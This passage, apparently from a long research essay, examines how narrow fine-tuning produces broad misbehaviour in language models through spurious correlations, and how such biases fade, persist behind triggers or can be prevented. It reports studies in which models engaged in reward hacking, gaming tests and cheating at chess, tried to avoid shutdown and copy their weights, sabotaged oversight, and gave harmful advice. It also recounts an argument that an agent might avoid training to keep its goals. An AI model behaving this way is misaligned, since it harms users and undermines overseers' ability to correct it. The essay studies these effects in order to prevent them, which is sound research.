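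| Insecure code | 48% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 40% | 5% |

Schreiber and Goldstein give about 42% for Qwen3-32B after medical training, possibly because their figure comes from different test questions.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets with the same settings. After training on insecure code, the models' average rate of misaligned answers to the original eight questions was 0.00. But in a larger test of specific behaviours, they scored 0.18 for increased discrimination, where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. A model that went from 10% discriminatory answers to about 26% would score 0.18. The original finding holds up for GPT-4o, but insecure code often has a weaker or narrower effect in open models.

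### Incoherent answers and lost ability

Excluding incoherent answers can change the reported rate of misalignment considerably. Suppose a trained model gives 1,000 answers, of which 250 are incoherent, and 150 of the other 750 are misaligned. The reported rate is 20%, but the rate over all answers is 15%. If the judge also rated half of the incoherent answers harmful, counting those would raise the overall rate to 27.5%. In Domingues and colleagues' tests, the share of coherent answers fell by an average of 26.5 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 23 points in Ministral-3-14B.

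A loss of ability can also look like misalignment. A judge that compares answers with known facts may not be able to tell whether a wrong answer comes from lost knowledge or deception. Ministral-3-14B had the largest average shift towards misbehaviour, 0.57 on the same scale, but it also lost 6.7 points on tests of ability. Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9 points and shifted by only 0.22, so lost ability can't fully explain the shifts.

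These problems make it hard to compare misalignment rates across studies. They don't explain why GPT-4o suggested a hitman, because that answer is coherent and doesn't come from forgetting a fact.

### The argument for a spurious correlation

The argument that emergent misalignment is a spurious correlation has four premises.

1. In the training data, malicious intent accompanies the insecure code.
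2. A model can do the coding task without that intent.
3. Fine-tuning on the code teaches the model the intent as well.
4. The intent then affects answers on other subjects.

If all four are true, the malicious intent is a correlate and the harmful answers are spillover from it.

The first premise is hard to check because the data contains no statement of intent. Betley and colleagues filtered out anything that explicitly mentioned security. According to the *Peer Review File*, the words "kill" and "exploit" never appear, and "payload" appears five times in 6,000 examples, always as part of an ordinary function call. The model would have to infer malice from the assistant repeatedly supplying flawed code without mentioning the flaws.

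Inferring malice from flawed code is reasonable but not certain. Suppose a malicious programmer plants a flaw in 90% of programs and a careless one leaves a flaw in 30%. Each flawed program is three times as likely to come from the malicious programmer. If the programs are independent, ten flawed ones in a row favour malice over carelessness by 59,049 to 1. But a programmer who has never learned about security might also write flawed code 90% of the time, and we couldn't tell this person from the malicious one by the code alone.

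Another experiment by Betley and colleagues makes the first premise easier to accept. They instructed a model to be evil and misaligned, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then removed the instruction from the data. The resulting 14,927 examples often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The malicious instruction is a common cause, like the selection of right-leaning finance documents. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on these sequences, but not after training on sequences written without the instruction or under a harmless one. The effect was strongest when the test questions were formatted like the training examples.

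Whether the second premise holds depends on how one describes the task. Writing working code doesn't require malice, and neither does writing insecure code for someone who asks for it. But the training teaches the model to give flawed code to people who expect sound code, without mentioning the flaws, and an assistant that does this knowingly is already deceiving its users.

### What the teaching control holds fixed

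The main evidence for the third premise is a control in which the user explicitly asks for insecure code, for example for a computer security class, and the assistant answers with the same code as before. Models trained on this version did not show similar misalignment on the standard questions. Betley and colleagues take this as evidence that the assistant's perceived intent matters, not just the content of its answers.

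Because the answers are identical, the control rules out the code's vocabulary, length and flaws as sufficient causes. Domingues and colleagues instead kept the prompts the same and replaced the bad answers with good ones, for 12 of their 13 datasets. The models trained on good answers showed almost no increase in misbehaviour. Together, these comparisons suggest that the misbehaviour depends on how the answer relates to the request, although they used different models and data.

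When the user asks for insecure code, the prompts contain new words and the answer gives the user what they wanted, so more changes than the malicious intent. A referee suggests in the *Peer Review File* that the teaching prompts may provide a strong harmless context that prevents the behaviour from spreading. On this view, the model needn't have inferred anything about the assistant's motives.

The two versions may also train the model by different amounts. Ren and Sutherland's analysis of gradients showed that training on an answer affects the model's other answers less when the model already gives that answer a high probability. Suppose the original model chooses flawed code for 5% of ordinary requests and for 80% of requests that ask for flaws. In a simple choice between flawed and sound code, the training update towards flawed code is proportional to one minus its current probability.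 This factor is 0.95 for ordinary requests and 0.20 for requests that ask for flaws, so the update is nearly five times as strong for ordinary requests. Comparing models that had moved equally far from the original model would show whether this explains part of the result.

A later experiment weakens the evidence from the teaching control. *Conditional misalignment* repeated the teaching version with GPT-4.1 and found significant misalignment when the test prompts contained cues from training, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. The training had still taught the model something harmful, but the harm appeared in fewer contexts. This is hard to explain with the inferred-intent account, which predicts that a mention of education should make the model act like a helpful teacher. The teaching control therefore shows that the prompt affects where misalignment appears,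 but not that training on requested flaws is harmless.

Another control could separate the effect of intent from the effect of a harmless context. The user could mention a security class but ask for ordinary working code, and the answers could contain the same undisclosed flaws. Misalignment should return if perceived deception causes it. If the educational context is enough to prevent misalignment, the model should still behave well on ordinary questions.

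Examples in a prompt provide another test of the third premise. If a model infers malice from flawed code, showing it several examples should have some effect even without fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment in which examples of bad medical and security advice produced misalignment in 2% to 17% of answers, while examples of insecure code produced none. This result doesn't refute the premise, because a prompt holds far fewer examples than a training set, but insecure code may be weak evidence about its author's character.

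### Whether one intent explains the other behaviours

The fourth premise implies that the harmful answers have a common source. Betley and colleagues found that behaviour changed well beyond the eight questions. The models gave more false answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and were more likely to deceive. But such a wide range of bad behaviour could come from one general intent or from several separate changes.

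Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of trained models that had identical misalignment rates on the original questions. In a typical pair, the largest difference in any one behaviour was 0.28, four times the difference expected from the choice of test items alone. For example, one model might have become much more deceptive and the other more discriminatory. These differences are evidence against a single malicious intent that affects every behaviour by a fixed amount. They don't rule out a shared intent, because many pairs involved different starting models, which may express the same intent differently.

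The answer format also affects misalignment. When Betley and colleagues required answers in the form of a Python string, misalignment rose in every insecure-code model, including some that had seemed unaffected. The models may have learned the harmful behaviour partly as a way of answering in code. Their self-descriptions don't resolve the question either, since the insecure-code models that Weckauff and colleagues tested described themselves as similar to a safe system.

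### Reward hacking on harmless tasks

Misalignment can also follow training on data without harmful answers. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues collected 1,073 short dialogues covering 35 kinds of low-stakes task, such as writing a poem or a simple function. In each, the user explained how they would grade the answer, for example by checking for polite phrases. The assistant gave a poor answer that scored well by that measure, a behaviour known as reward hacking. GPT-4o wrote the dialogues, and a filter removed harmful or dishonest ones.

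Fine-tuning on these dialogues taught GPT-4.1 to exploit other measures too, and the model tried to cheat in 94% of chess games. It also described setting up a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to avoid shutdown. It generally gave misaligned answers less often than models trained on insecure code or harmful medical advice. But it did worse in some tests and was more likely to try to copy its weights to avoid deletion.

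Malicious intent is less obviously correlated with the training answers here, because they harm nobody. Their common feature is closer to following the letter of a request while ignoring its purpose. Someone can write a poem to score well on a crude measure without wanting power over the world, so the link between this training and the model's more extreme answers still looks spurious.

Taylor and colleagues also found that broad misalignment emerged only after training on a wide variety of tasks, and not after training on the coding tasks alone. This fits the earlier model of shared and topic-specific weights, in which training on more topics increases the effect on untrained ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, as quoted in the *Peer Review File*, similarly found that reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but not broader misalignment.

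### Old bird names and a warmer tone

In the bird-name experiment described earlier, the old names correlate with a period of history. The task did not require the model to answer other questions in a nineteenth-century voice, since a modern ornithologist can recite old bird names and still know how many states the United States has today.

The persona account explains why a few names could be enough. Suppose a model gives a nineteenth-century writer a weight of 1 in 10,000, and each archaic name is 20 times as likely to come from such a writer as from a modern one. If the names are independent evidence, three names raise the weight to about 44%, and four raise it to 94%. The conservative commentator in the earlier example needed about 100 answers to reach a similar weight because each answer was much weaker evidence.

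A teaching control would be just as useful here. If users asked what people called a bird in the nineteenth century, the same names would no longer be evidence that the assistant was writing in that century. If the shift then disappeared, it would depend on the apparent date of the author. Researchers would also have to test prompts that mention history, since the shift might persist there as it did in the educational coding models.

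Training for a warm tone is closer to what a company might do. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used instructions for rewriting answers in a more empathetic and informal style while preserving all facts and technical details and not making the answers much longer. Models trained for warmth still became less reliable and more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users who were wrong.

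Errors are a good candidate for spurious spillover, because a kind answer can be accurate and the instructions required accuracy. Sycophancy is harder to classify, because the instructions also asked for answers that validate the user's feelings, and a model could extend this to the user's beliefs. That would be an overly broad version of the target behaviour. Sycophancy could also come from a correlation in the pretraining text, where people who write warmly may correct each other less often. Comparing the warm model with one trained on the same answers in a cold tone separates the effect of warmth from that of fine-tuning in general.

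### Loss of safety training

Emergent misalignment could instead be a form of forgetting. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that narrow fine-tuning undoes some of a model's safety training. The harmful answers would then come from tendencies the model had before that training, and the insecure code wouldn't need to teach any malicious intent.

Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this account. Models that started out better aligned deteriorated more, with a correlation of −0.60 that remained after controlling for model size. But a model that starts at 9 on their ten-point scale can also lose more points than one that starts at 4. They acknowledge that the pattern may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

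A referee made a similar objection in the *Peer Review File*. Earlier work had found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests, so the referee suggested that narrow training might simply weaken refusal everywhere. Betley and colleagues replied that emergent misalignment differs from weakened refusal. They had trained other models to comply with harmful requests, and these did not become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models typically still refused such requests but gave harmful answers to innocent questions.

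The base-model results are also hard to explain as lost safety training. Betley and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a base model that had not been trained as an assistant, on either secure or insecure code. The insecure version gave many more misaligned answers, although it had no safety training to lose. This evidence is limited because the trained base model answered everything with code. The researchers had to place each question inside a small web application, and some harmful answers were hard to separate from the insecure code the model had learned to write.

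Lost safety training may still contribute to the effect. The weights in the sum over personas must add up to one, so a lower weight on the safe assistant means a higher weight on other personas. Fine-tuning on secure code shows how much damage similar training does without flawed answers. In the cases where the effect occurred, the insecure-code models did much worse than the secure-code models, so forgetting caused by fine-tuning in general can't explain most of it.

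### Harmful acts and bad character

The link may not be spurious at all, because someone who secretly sabotages other people's programs is more likely than average to lie or cause harm elsewhere. On this view, a model that generalises from sabotage to other misconduct has learned a real connection between harmful acts and bad character, and it misbehaves more widely because researchers trained it to perform harmful acts.

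A real correlation can still be spurious for a particular task. Archaic bird names suggest a nineteenth-century author, but the developers wanted the model to learn only the names. Similarly, sabotage may be good evidence of a bad character, even though a model doesn't need a bad character to do it. A company might train a model to plant flaws in practice programs for its security staff to find, but it wouldn't want the model to encourage customers to commit violence as well.

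The objection is stronger for behaviour close to the training task. If a model has learned to hide flaws from users, lying about whether a program is safe is almost the same behaviour in a new setting. Giving dangerous medical advice is less similar, and saying that AI should enslave humans is less similar still. A general tendency to harm users could connect all three, but the training task explains the less similar behaviours less well.

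The extreme answers pass the first of the three tests from the beginning, because a model can write insecure code without giving them. They pass the second only if the link between insecure code and bad character counts as a product of the data. The researchers chose to leave out any warning or innocent request, but the model probably learned that link in pretraining. On the third test, changing the request removes the shift on standard questions, but some of it returns when prompts mention education.

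## Whether the bias fades when the correlation breaks

Models often go through several rounds of training, so a model that picked up a political slant from financial advice, or a tendency to cause harm from insecure code, may next train on data without that link. The bias fades if the behaviour returns to its earlier level after the correlation ends. The correlation can break in four ways, and whether the bias fades depends on which one occurs.

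1. The correlation fails only in use, and the model gets no more training.
2. Training continues on data in which the correlate never appears.
3. Training continues on decorrelated data, in which the correlate appears but no longer predicts the label or the reward.
4. Training continues and penalises the correlate.

### Use without further training

The bias can't fade unless someone changes the weights. A user can correct the model within a conversation, because the correction becomes part of the prompt, but the next conversation starts from the same weights.

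In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left of each level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

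A success rate can hide this kind of bias. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with random coin positions. An agent that only runs to the right will often hit the coin on the way, so this figure doesn't show that the agent was looking for the coin.

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity while it runs. Vetter and colleagues reduced misbehaviour in misaligned models to near its original rate by changing the strength of single features. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the misbehaviour should return when the adjustment stops.

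### The least-squares weight after the break

The earlier least-squares example, trained with a penalty on large weights, ended with a weight of 0.725 on the causal feature c and 0.225 on the spurious feature s. Suppose training now continues without that penalty. Each gradient step of size η changes the spurious weight to

w_s − η × ((w_c − 1) E[cs] + w_s E[s²]).

If the new data are decorrelated, E[cs] is 0 and E[s²] is still 1, so each step multiplies the spurious weight by 1 − η. With η = 0.1, ten steps reduce it from 0.225 to about 0.078. If s never occurs in the new data, both averages are 0 and the weight doesn't change. The table shows the results for these and two other cases.

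| Later training data | Spurious weight after ten steps |
|---|---|
| Same correlation as before (0.9) | 0.223 |
| s never occurs | 0.225 |
| s is uncorrelated with c | 0.078 |
| Correlation reversed (−0.9) | 0.008 |

When s never occurs, the causal weight still rises towards 1, so the model eventually makes almost no errors on the new data. A developer who tested it only on similar data would conclude that the bias was gone, but the weight on s would still be 0.225 and would affect predictions again when s reappeared. Keeping the penalty on large weights would shrink the weight on s, but only to 0.203 after ten steps.

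The first row shows that removing the cause of the bias may not remove the bias. Without the penalty, the best spurious weight is zero even on the old data. But while the two features are so similar, moving weight from one to the other hardly changes the predictions, so the gradient that would move it is tiny.

Training on data with the correlation reversed removes the spurious weight fastest, but it can also create the opposite bias. If training runs to convergence with the penalty still on and a correlation of −0.9, the weight settles at −0.225.

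### Creature metaphors after the reward changes

Decorrelated training works differently when the training signal is a reward. In the earlier example, a reward for playfulness raised the share of answers with a creature metaphor from 4% to 6.4%. Suppose the developers replace that reward with one for accuracy, and answers with a creature metaphor are accurate exactly as often as the others. The metaphor then has no covariance with the reward, so its expected rate stays at 6.4%.

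In the least-squares example, by contrast, relying on an uncorrelated feature causes errors, and correcting them reduces the feature's weight. A creature metaphor that doesn't affect accuracy doesn't lower the reward, so training has no error to correct. The metaphor's frequency can still drift by chance or through shared weights, as happened when code reasoning increased under random rewards.

Other rewards would make the metaphor less common. If the developers rewarded dry answers as strongly as they had rewarded playful ones, the next update would exactly undo the previous one and return the metaphor to its original 4%. If they instead subtracted 1 from the reward of every answer with a creature, a step of η = 1 would reduce the metaphor to 2.5%, while playful answers would fall only from 64% to 63%.

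Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards using the correlate as often as the training answers do, whether or not the correlate predicts anything. If people write the new answers and use creatures in 4% of them, the model should move back towards 4%. If the answers are a representative sample from the biased model, 6.4% of them use creatures and the habit stays. Preference training is closer to the least-squares case, since pairs in which the correlate doesn't predict the winner push the correlate's weight towards zero, as tie training does.

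The bias therefore fades only if the new training penalises the correlated feature, or if the new answers show that feature less often than the model does. Later data can be "decorrelated" without meeting either condition.

### Which model the KL penalty refers to

A KL penalty can restore the original rate even when the new reward is independent of the metaphor. If the reference model is the original model, using creature metaphors more often than it does increases the penalty without increasing the reward, so the optimal policy uses them at the original rate of 4%.

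To follow the return step by step, treat the penalty as part of the reward, so that each answer loses

β × ln(current probability / reference probability).

After training with the playful reward, this logarithm is 1 higher for playful answers than for dry ones. Each step of the idealised update multiplies that gap by 1 − ηβ. With ηβ at 0.1, ten steps reduce the gap to 0.35 and the share of answers with a creature to about 4.9%.

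If the biased model is the reference, the KL penalty is zero at a metaphor rate of 6.4%, so the rate stays there. The penalty would also limit any attempt to lower the rate. If β is 1 and each metaphor reduces the reward by 0.1, the rate falls only to 5.9%, however long training lasts. Developers often start each round with a fresh copy of the current model as the reference, and the penalty then preserves whatever earlier rounds added.

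Even a penalty towards the original model may do little about creatures in bedtime stories if the training prompts are all about mathematics.

### When the model stops producing the alternative

Reinforcement learning can correct a habit only if the model sometimes does something else. Creature metaphors appear in only 6.4% of answers, so training has many answers without one to reward. But suppose a habit appears in 99.9% of answers and the reward now favours answers without it. All 16 answers in a group would have the habit 98.4% of the time. If only one answer in a million lacked the habit, the chance of finding one in 1,000 groups would be 1.6%, so training on those groups would almost certainly leave the habit in place.

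In *Reward is not the optimization target*, AI safety researcher Alex Turner makes a more ambitious version of this argument. Some reinforcement learning methods are proven to find the behaviour with the highest reward, but the proofs assume that the agent keeps trying every action. Turner argues that an agent that did this in the real world would soon destroy itself. If there were a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world, for example, a method that met the assumption would eventually send the agent there, but a real agent might never find out how rewarding the drug is.

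On this view, an agent first learns to pursue something that accompanies reward, such as putting rubbish in a bin. If it can later predict how training will change it, it may foresee that pressing its reward button would make it pursue button presses instead of clean rooms. It then has a reason not to press the button, and its early goal lasts because it avoids the experience that would replace that goal.

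The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objects in the comments that a policy of choosing actions expected to bring reward will tend to outperform a policy of completing the task, so gradient descent should favour the reward-seeking policy over time. He thinks gaps in exploration could protect the task-completing policy only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice, which he calls an extremely strong condition.

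Another commenter, Steve Byrnes, answers that the task and the reward need to match only in the first examples the agent encounters. If the agent starts pursuing the task then, and understands its situation well enough, it can avoid the cases where the two differ. Lukas Finnveden finds this plausible when the differences are rare and large, such as an opportunity to seize control of the reward, but less so when small differences are constant, because the agent can then nearly always do slightly better by working out what earns the most reward.

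Finnveden's distinction seems the most useful one for fine-tuning. Training comparisons will keep penalising a political slant if it slightly lowers reward on many ordinary prompts, but the slant can last if it affects reward only on a few subjects that the training prompts rarely cover.

Language models also have less control over their experience than the agents in this debate. Developers choose the prompts and can supply answers that the model would never write itself. When a rare answer earns more than the usual ones, GRPO pushes the model strongly towards it. If one answer in a group of 16 earns more than the other 15, which all earn the same, its advantage is +3.9 and each of theirs is −0.26. The argument from exploration applies better to a model that works on its own for long periods, because its early choices determine which situations it meets later.

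Both sides of the debate rely on reasoning rather than experiments. The comments are also mostly about whether an agent will come to pursue reward itself, which is a harder question than whether a stylistic habit will fade.

### A few exceptions in games

Langosco and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomising its position in just 2% of levels made the agents much better at pursuing the coin in tests where its position was always random, and randomising more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that an agent learned to find the coin anywhere in a level after training with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level.

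Results from a maze game were less encouraging. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner, then widened the region where it could appear. As the region grew, the agents got better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. Training can therefore preserve reliance on an imperfect correlate if it remains useful enough.

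In these experiments, the counterexamples were part of the training that formed the habit, so the results show that a few can be enough to prevent a bias, but not how many it takes to remove one that an agent already has.

### Retraining the last layer

Experiments on image classifiers come closer to testing removal. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on pictures of waterbirds and landbirds, 95% of them on a matching background of water or land. Its accuracy was only 73.8% on its worst combination of bird and background. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its accuracy on the harder type of bird was 93.7%, nearly as high as the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced data. The first network had learned to recognise the birds but still relied on the background.

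Kirichenko and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, which combines the network's features into an answer, on a small set with equal numbers of every combination. The network now relied mainly on the bird. This closely resembles the least-squares example, because the last layer computes a weighted sum of existing features.

Earlier studies had reported that retraining the last layer helped even when the new data was as unbalanced as the original training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found no improvement when the two datasets really had the same balance, and they attribute the gains mainly to better balance in the new data. The least-squares weight likewise hardly changed while the old correlation continued.

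Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group but that the models remain susceptible to spurious correlations. Retraining the last layer can change only how the network uses its features. If one feature mixes information about the disease with information about the hospital, for example, the last layer can't fully separate them.

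### Abilities that return after a few steps

Retraining the last layer also leaves the background features inside the network, so a bias that has faded from the answers may be easy to bring back. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) studied this in small models whose abilities the researchers could control. In one task, a model that could count one letter in a string had to learn to count another. In some of the fine-tuning data, the researchers added a spurious correlation by keeping the difference between the two counts constant. If every string had three more b's than a's, for example, the model could count the a's and add three.

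Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. It typically adds a thin transformation on top of them, which they call a wrapper. Removing a few weights or neurons could make the original ability reappear, and so could further training on the original task, often within a few gradient steps. They saw similar behaviour in language models trained on simple children's stories.

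If a slant from fine-tuning is only a wrapper, a little ordinary data may remove it quickly. But the training that removes the slant may also add only a wrapper, and then a little slanted data could bring the slant back. A thorough test would train the corrected model on the old correlation again and check whether it picks up the slant faster than a model that never had it. Jain and colleagues used much smaller models and simpler tasks than commercial fine-tuning does, so their experiments make both possibilities plausible but don't show how common either is.

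### Reversing emergent misalignment

The fastest reported reversal in a large language model took 35 training steps of four examples each. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned, meaning it behaved harmfully, after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then trained it on secure code. After the 35 steps, only 0.1% of its answers counted as misaligned, and these came from a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice for the same number of steps reduced the share to 0.5%.

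That is far less data than the 6,000 examples used in the original training, although the misalignment may have appeared well before the end of that training. In the persona account, each correct answer in the later data is also evidence against a harmful character, so the later data did more than leave the correlate out.

The reversal was less complete on a broader set of questions. Every kind of misbehaviour decreased, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on health advice. The researchers suggest that data from the original subject reverses the original training more effectively, while data from another subject mainly suppresses the spread of misbehaviour to other topics.

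Harmless data doesn't always reverse misbehaviour. The same researchers had a version of GPT-4o for internal evaluations that sometimes recommended suicide without being asked about it. Fine-tuning it on harmless human-written data made these recommendations more common. They caution that light fine-tuning may not work on other kinds of misalignment.

### Misbehaviour that remains behind a prompt

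Standard questions can also miss misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* reports fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 first on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. It gave misaligned answers about ten times as often when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure-code data.

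Even then, the rate was only 0.41%. With eight questions, 100 answers to each and three training runs, that is about 10 misaligned answers out of 2,400, most of them to two of the questions. With the same prompt, models trained on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% chat gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time. The later chat training therefore probably removed most of the hidden misbehaviour too, but it didn't bring the rate back to the original GPT-4o's zero. The researchers found similar results with another set of benign data and with DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model.

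The least-squares case in which s never occurs offers a simple explanation. Users rarely ask for Python strings in ordinary chat, so training on it gives the model little reason to change how it responds when they do. *Conditional misalignment* also cites earlier work in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave after a trigger, and the behaviour survived further supervised and reinforcement learning. Developers who know the original data can include its distinctive features in their tests, but those who don't know which examples caused the problem are unlikely to guess the right prompt.

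In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an internal feature associated with morally questionable characters became more active when only 5% of the training data was harmful, although the model still gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. Measuring this feature could help check whether it returns to its original level after a reversal.

### Training on the model's own answers

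The new data in the reversal experiments contained good answers, but developers also train models on their own outputs without checking which answers are right. One group of such methods, consistency training, makes a model respond similarly across different samples or wordings of a prompt. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven of these methods to models in which they had induced biases.

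To test a spurious correlation, the researchers fine-tuned models to predict the sentiment of restaurant reviews. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambience tended to have scores of 3 or 4, and the test data reversed this relationship. In five of the methods, the model produced new training answers, for example by writing several and keeping the one it gave the highest probability. The bias fell in 50% of the 173 runs with these methods, and the average change was under 4 percentage points for each method.

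This is to be expected if the training contains no information about the error. When a model trains on ordinary samples of its own answers, the expected update is zero, for the same reason that it is zero when all answers receive equal rewards. Selecting the model's most probable answers changes the update but adds no evidence that ambience is a poor guide to sentiment.

The other biases did change. The table shows how often each one fell.

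| Induced bias | Runs | Share in which the bias fell |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 160 | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 175 | 63% |
| Spurious correlation in reviews | 173 | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 174 | 25% |

The sycophancy result also involves a spurious correlation, although Africa and Mani list it separately. In the training data, users always proposed correct answers to arithmetic problems and the model confirmed them, so agreeing with the user coincided with giving the correct verdict. When users later proposed wrong answers, the model often agreed with those too, and consistency training usually made this worse.

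Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens behaviour that stays the same across samples and prompts, and weakens behaviour that varies. The sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of praise and agreement, while reward hacking took many forms. As a control, the researchers trained models on one answer per prompt, without scoring or selection. Reward hacking and emergent misalignment still tended to fall, while sycophancy hardly changed. The selection step may therefore cause the increase in sycophancy, but the researchers say there is still no complete causal account.

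The shares in the table don't show how large the changes were. In the control, emergent misalignment fell in 80% of runs, but by an average of only 0.8 percentage points. The effect also depended on the starting model. In one comparison of Llama models, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in base models but barely changed it in versions already trained as assistants.

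Two further methods trained the model to respond in the same way to paired prompts, one with a misleading cue and one without. On the restaurant reviews, one method reduced the bias in 14 of 20 runs and the other increased it in 14 of 20. Neither result is clearly different from chance. The methods reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment more consistently, in at least 95% of runs.

Consistency training also had the side effect of raising the models' average score for complying with harmful requests from 0.003 to 0.113. The score rose in 489 of 494 runs. A later round of training can therefore add a new bias without removing the original one.

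### Reinforcement learning at production scale

Most of this evidence comes from short supervised runs on biases that researchers induced deliberately. None of the reversal experiments described here concerns a political slant or a verbal habit. There is even less evidence about the long reinforcement learning runs that produce commercial models. *Conditional misalignment* tests some elements of such training, including data written by the model itself, but not reinforcement learning.

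MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied a realistic training process at Anthropic in which models learned to exploit flaws in the reward and became misaligned more broadly. Further safety training, which used human preferences and chat-like prompts, removed the misalignment from chat-like tests. On tests in which the models carried out tasks as agents, up to 70% of it remained. This resembles the result with Python strings, but the remaining effect was much larger. It suggests that a long training process can also leave a bias in place in situations that the later prompts don't cover.

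We can't tell from the goblin mentions in OpenAI's models whether a habit fades once it is no longer rewarded, because OpenAI also retired the personality that produced most of those mentions.

A direct test would reward playfulness until creature metaphors became more common, then switch to a reward independent of the metaphors. One copy of the model would train with a KL penalty for diverging from the original model, another with a KL penalty for diverging from the biased model, and a third with no penalty. According to the calculation, the metaphors will return to their earlier rate only in the first copy. If they also became rarer in the other two, the cause would have to be something the idealised update leaves out, such as weights shared between the metaphors and behaviour that the new reward discourages. The test would also need to include prompts unlike those in the later training,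 where the habit is most likely to survive.

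## Preventing the shift through data, prompts or updates

Later training may leave a bias in place or only confine it to certain prompts, so developers have good reason to stop it from forming. They can remove the correlation from the data, for example by adding left-leaning financial advice to the right-leaning Reddit documents. They can also keep the data but stop the model from learning the correlation, or delete the latent trait so that the model no longer represents a political leaning.

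### Deleting a trait that the task needs

Deleting the trait is the most drastic option, because the model may already use it for legitimate tasks. A financial assistant that couldn't represent a right-leaning outlook would struggle to summarise a conservative party's tax plan. Suppose the original model gives that trait a weight of 0.5 when processing text about tax policy, and fine-tuning on slanted documents raises it to 1.5. Deleting the trait would cut the weight to 0, while preventing fine-tuning from changing it would keep the useful 0.5.

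Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on subtly wrong medical advice, then removed one direction from the model's internal activity while it answered. This cut misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7% to 0.3%. But the model refused 65 of the 800 general questions and engaged with only a third of the medical ones. Its score for giving the kind of medical advice in its training data fell from 2.28 to 1.18 out of 5.

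The task was to give bad advice, which is unusually close to the unwanted trait. The timing of the removal also mattered. When the researchers removed the direction only during training and left it in place afterwards, the score rose to 2.85, but misaligned answers fell only to 1.3%.

### Balanced data and contrast examples

The simplest way to remove a correlation is to leave out the examples that carry it. Right-leaning documents made up only about 15% of the 16,358 Reddit finance documents that Gilligan-Lee and colleagues classified, so dropping them would have left plenty of material. Filtering removes many more good examples when nearly all of them also have the unwanted feature.

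Balancing keeps the slanted examples and adds others until the slant no longer correlates with the task. An even split doesn't always prevent a shift. If the original model leans right in 30% of its answers, supervised fine-tuning on data that leans right in 50% will still move it rightward.

Contrast examples are more precise. Each one pairs two answers that differ only in the correlated feature, such as the same pension advice with and without a remark about wasteful government. In preference training, developers can label such pairs as ties, rating both answers equally.

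Balancing and contrast examples both require developers to identify the correlate first, because they can't count slanted answers, or rewrite them without the slant, until they have noticed it. Balancing every feature as a precaution isn't feasible, because even ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, too many for a dataset of 200 examples to cover. Tie training on existing answers doesn't require identifying the correlate, only finding pairs of answers of equal quality.

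Adding unrelated good examples is easier, but it can hide a problem without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* tested GPT-4o fine-tuned on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. With a system prompt asking for a Python string, the rate was 22.3%, nearly as high as with 90% insecure code. In the experiment with poisonous fish recipes, a model trained on data with 20% harmful recipes gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, and never to one bored on a road trip.

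### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

Inoculation prompting leaves the training answers unchanged. Developers add a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts and remove it after training. Two research groups developed the method independently and published it in October 2025.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered other questions in English, often in capitals. When the prompts included a request for capitals instead, it answered in Spanish and almost never in capitals.

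The researchers suggest that the request makes the trait less surprising. A model that follows an instruction to speak Spanish already gives Spanish answers a high probability, so training on them changes the model little. They think the teaching version of the insecure-code data worked the same way.

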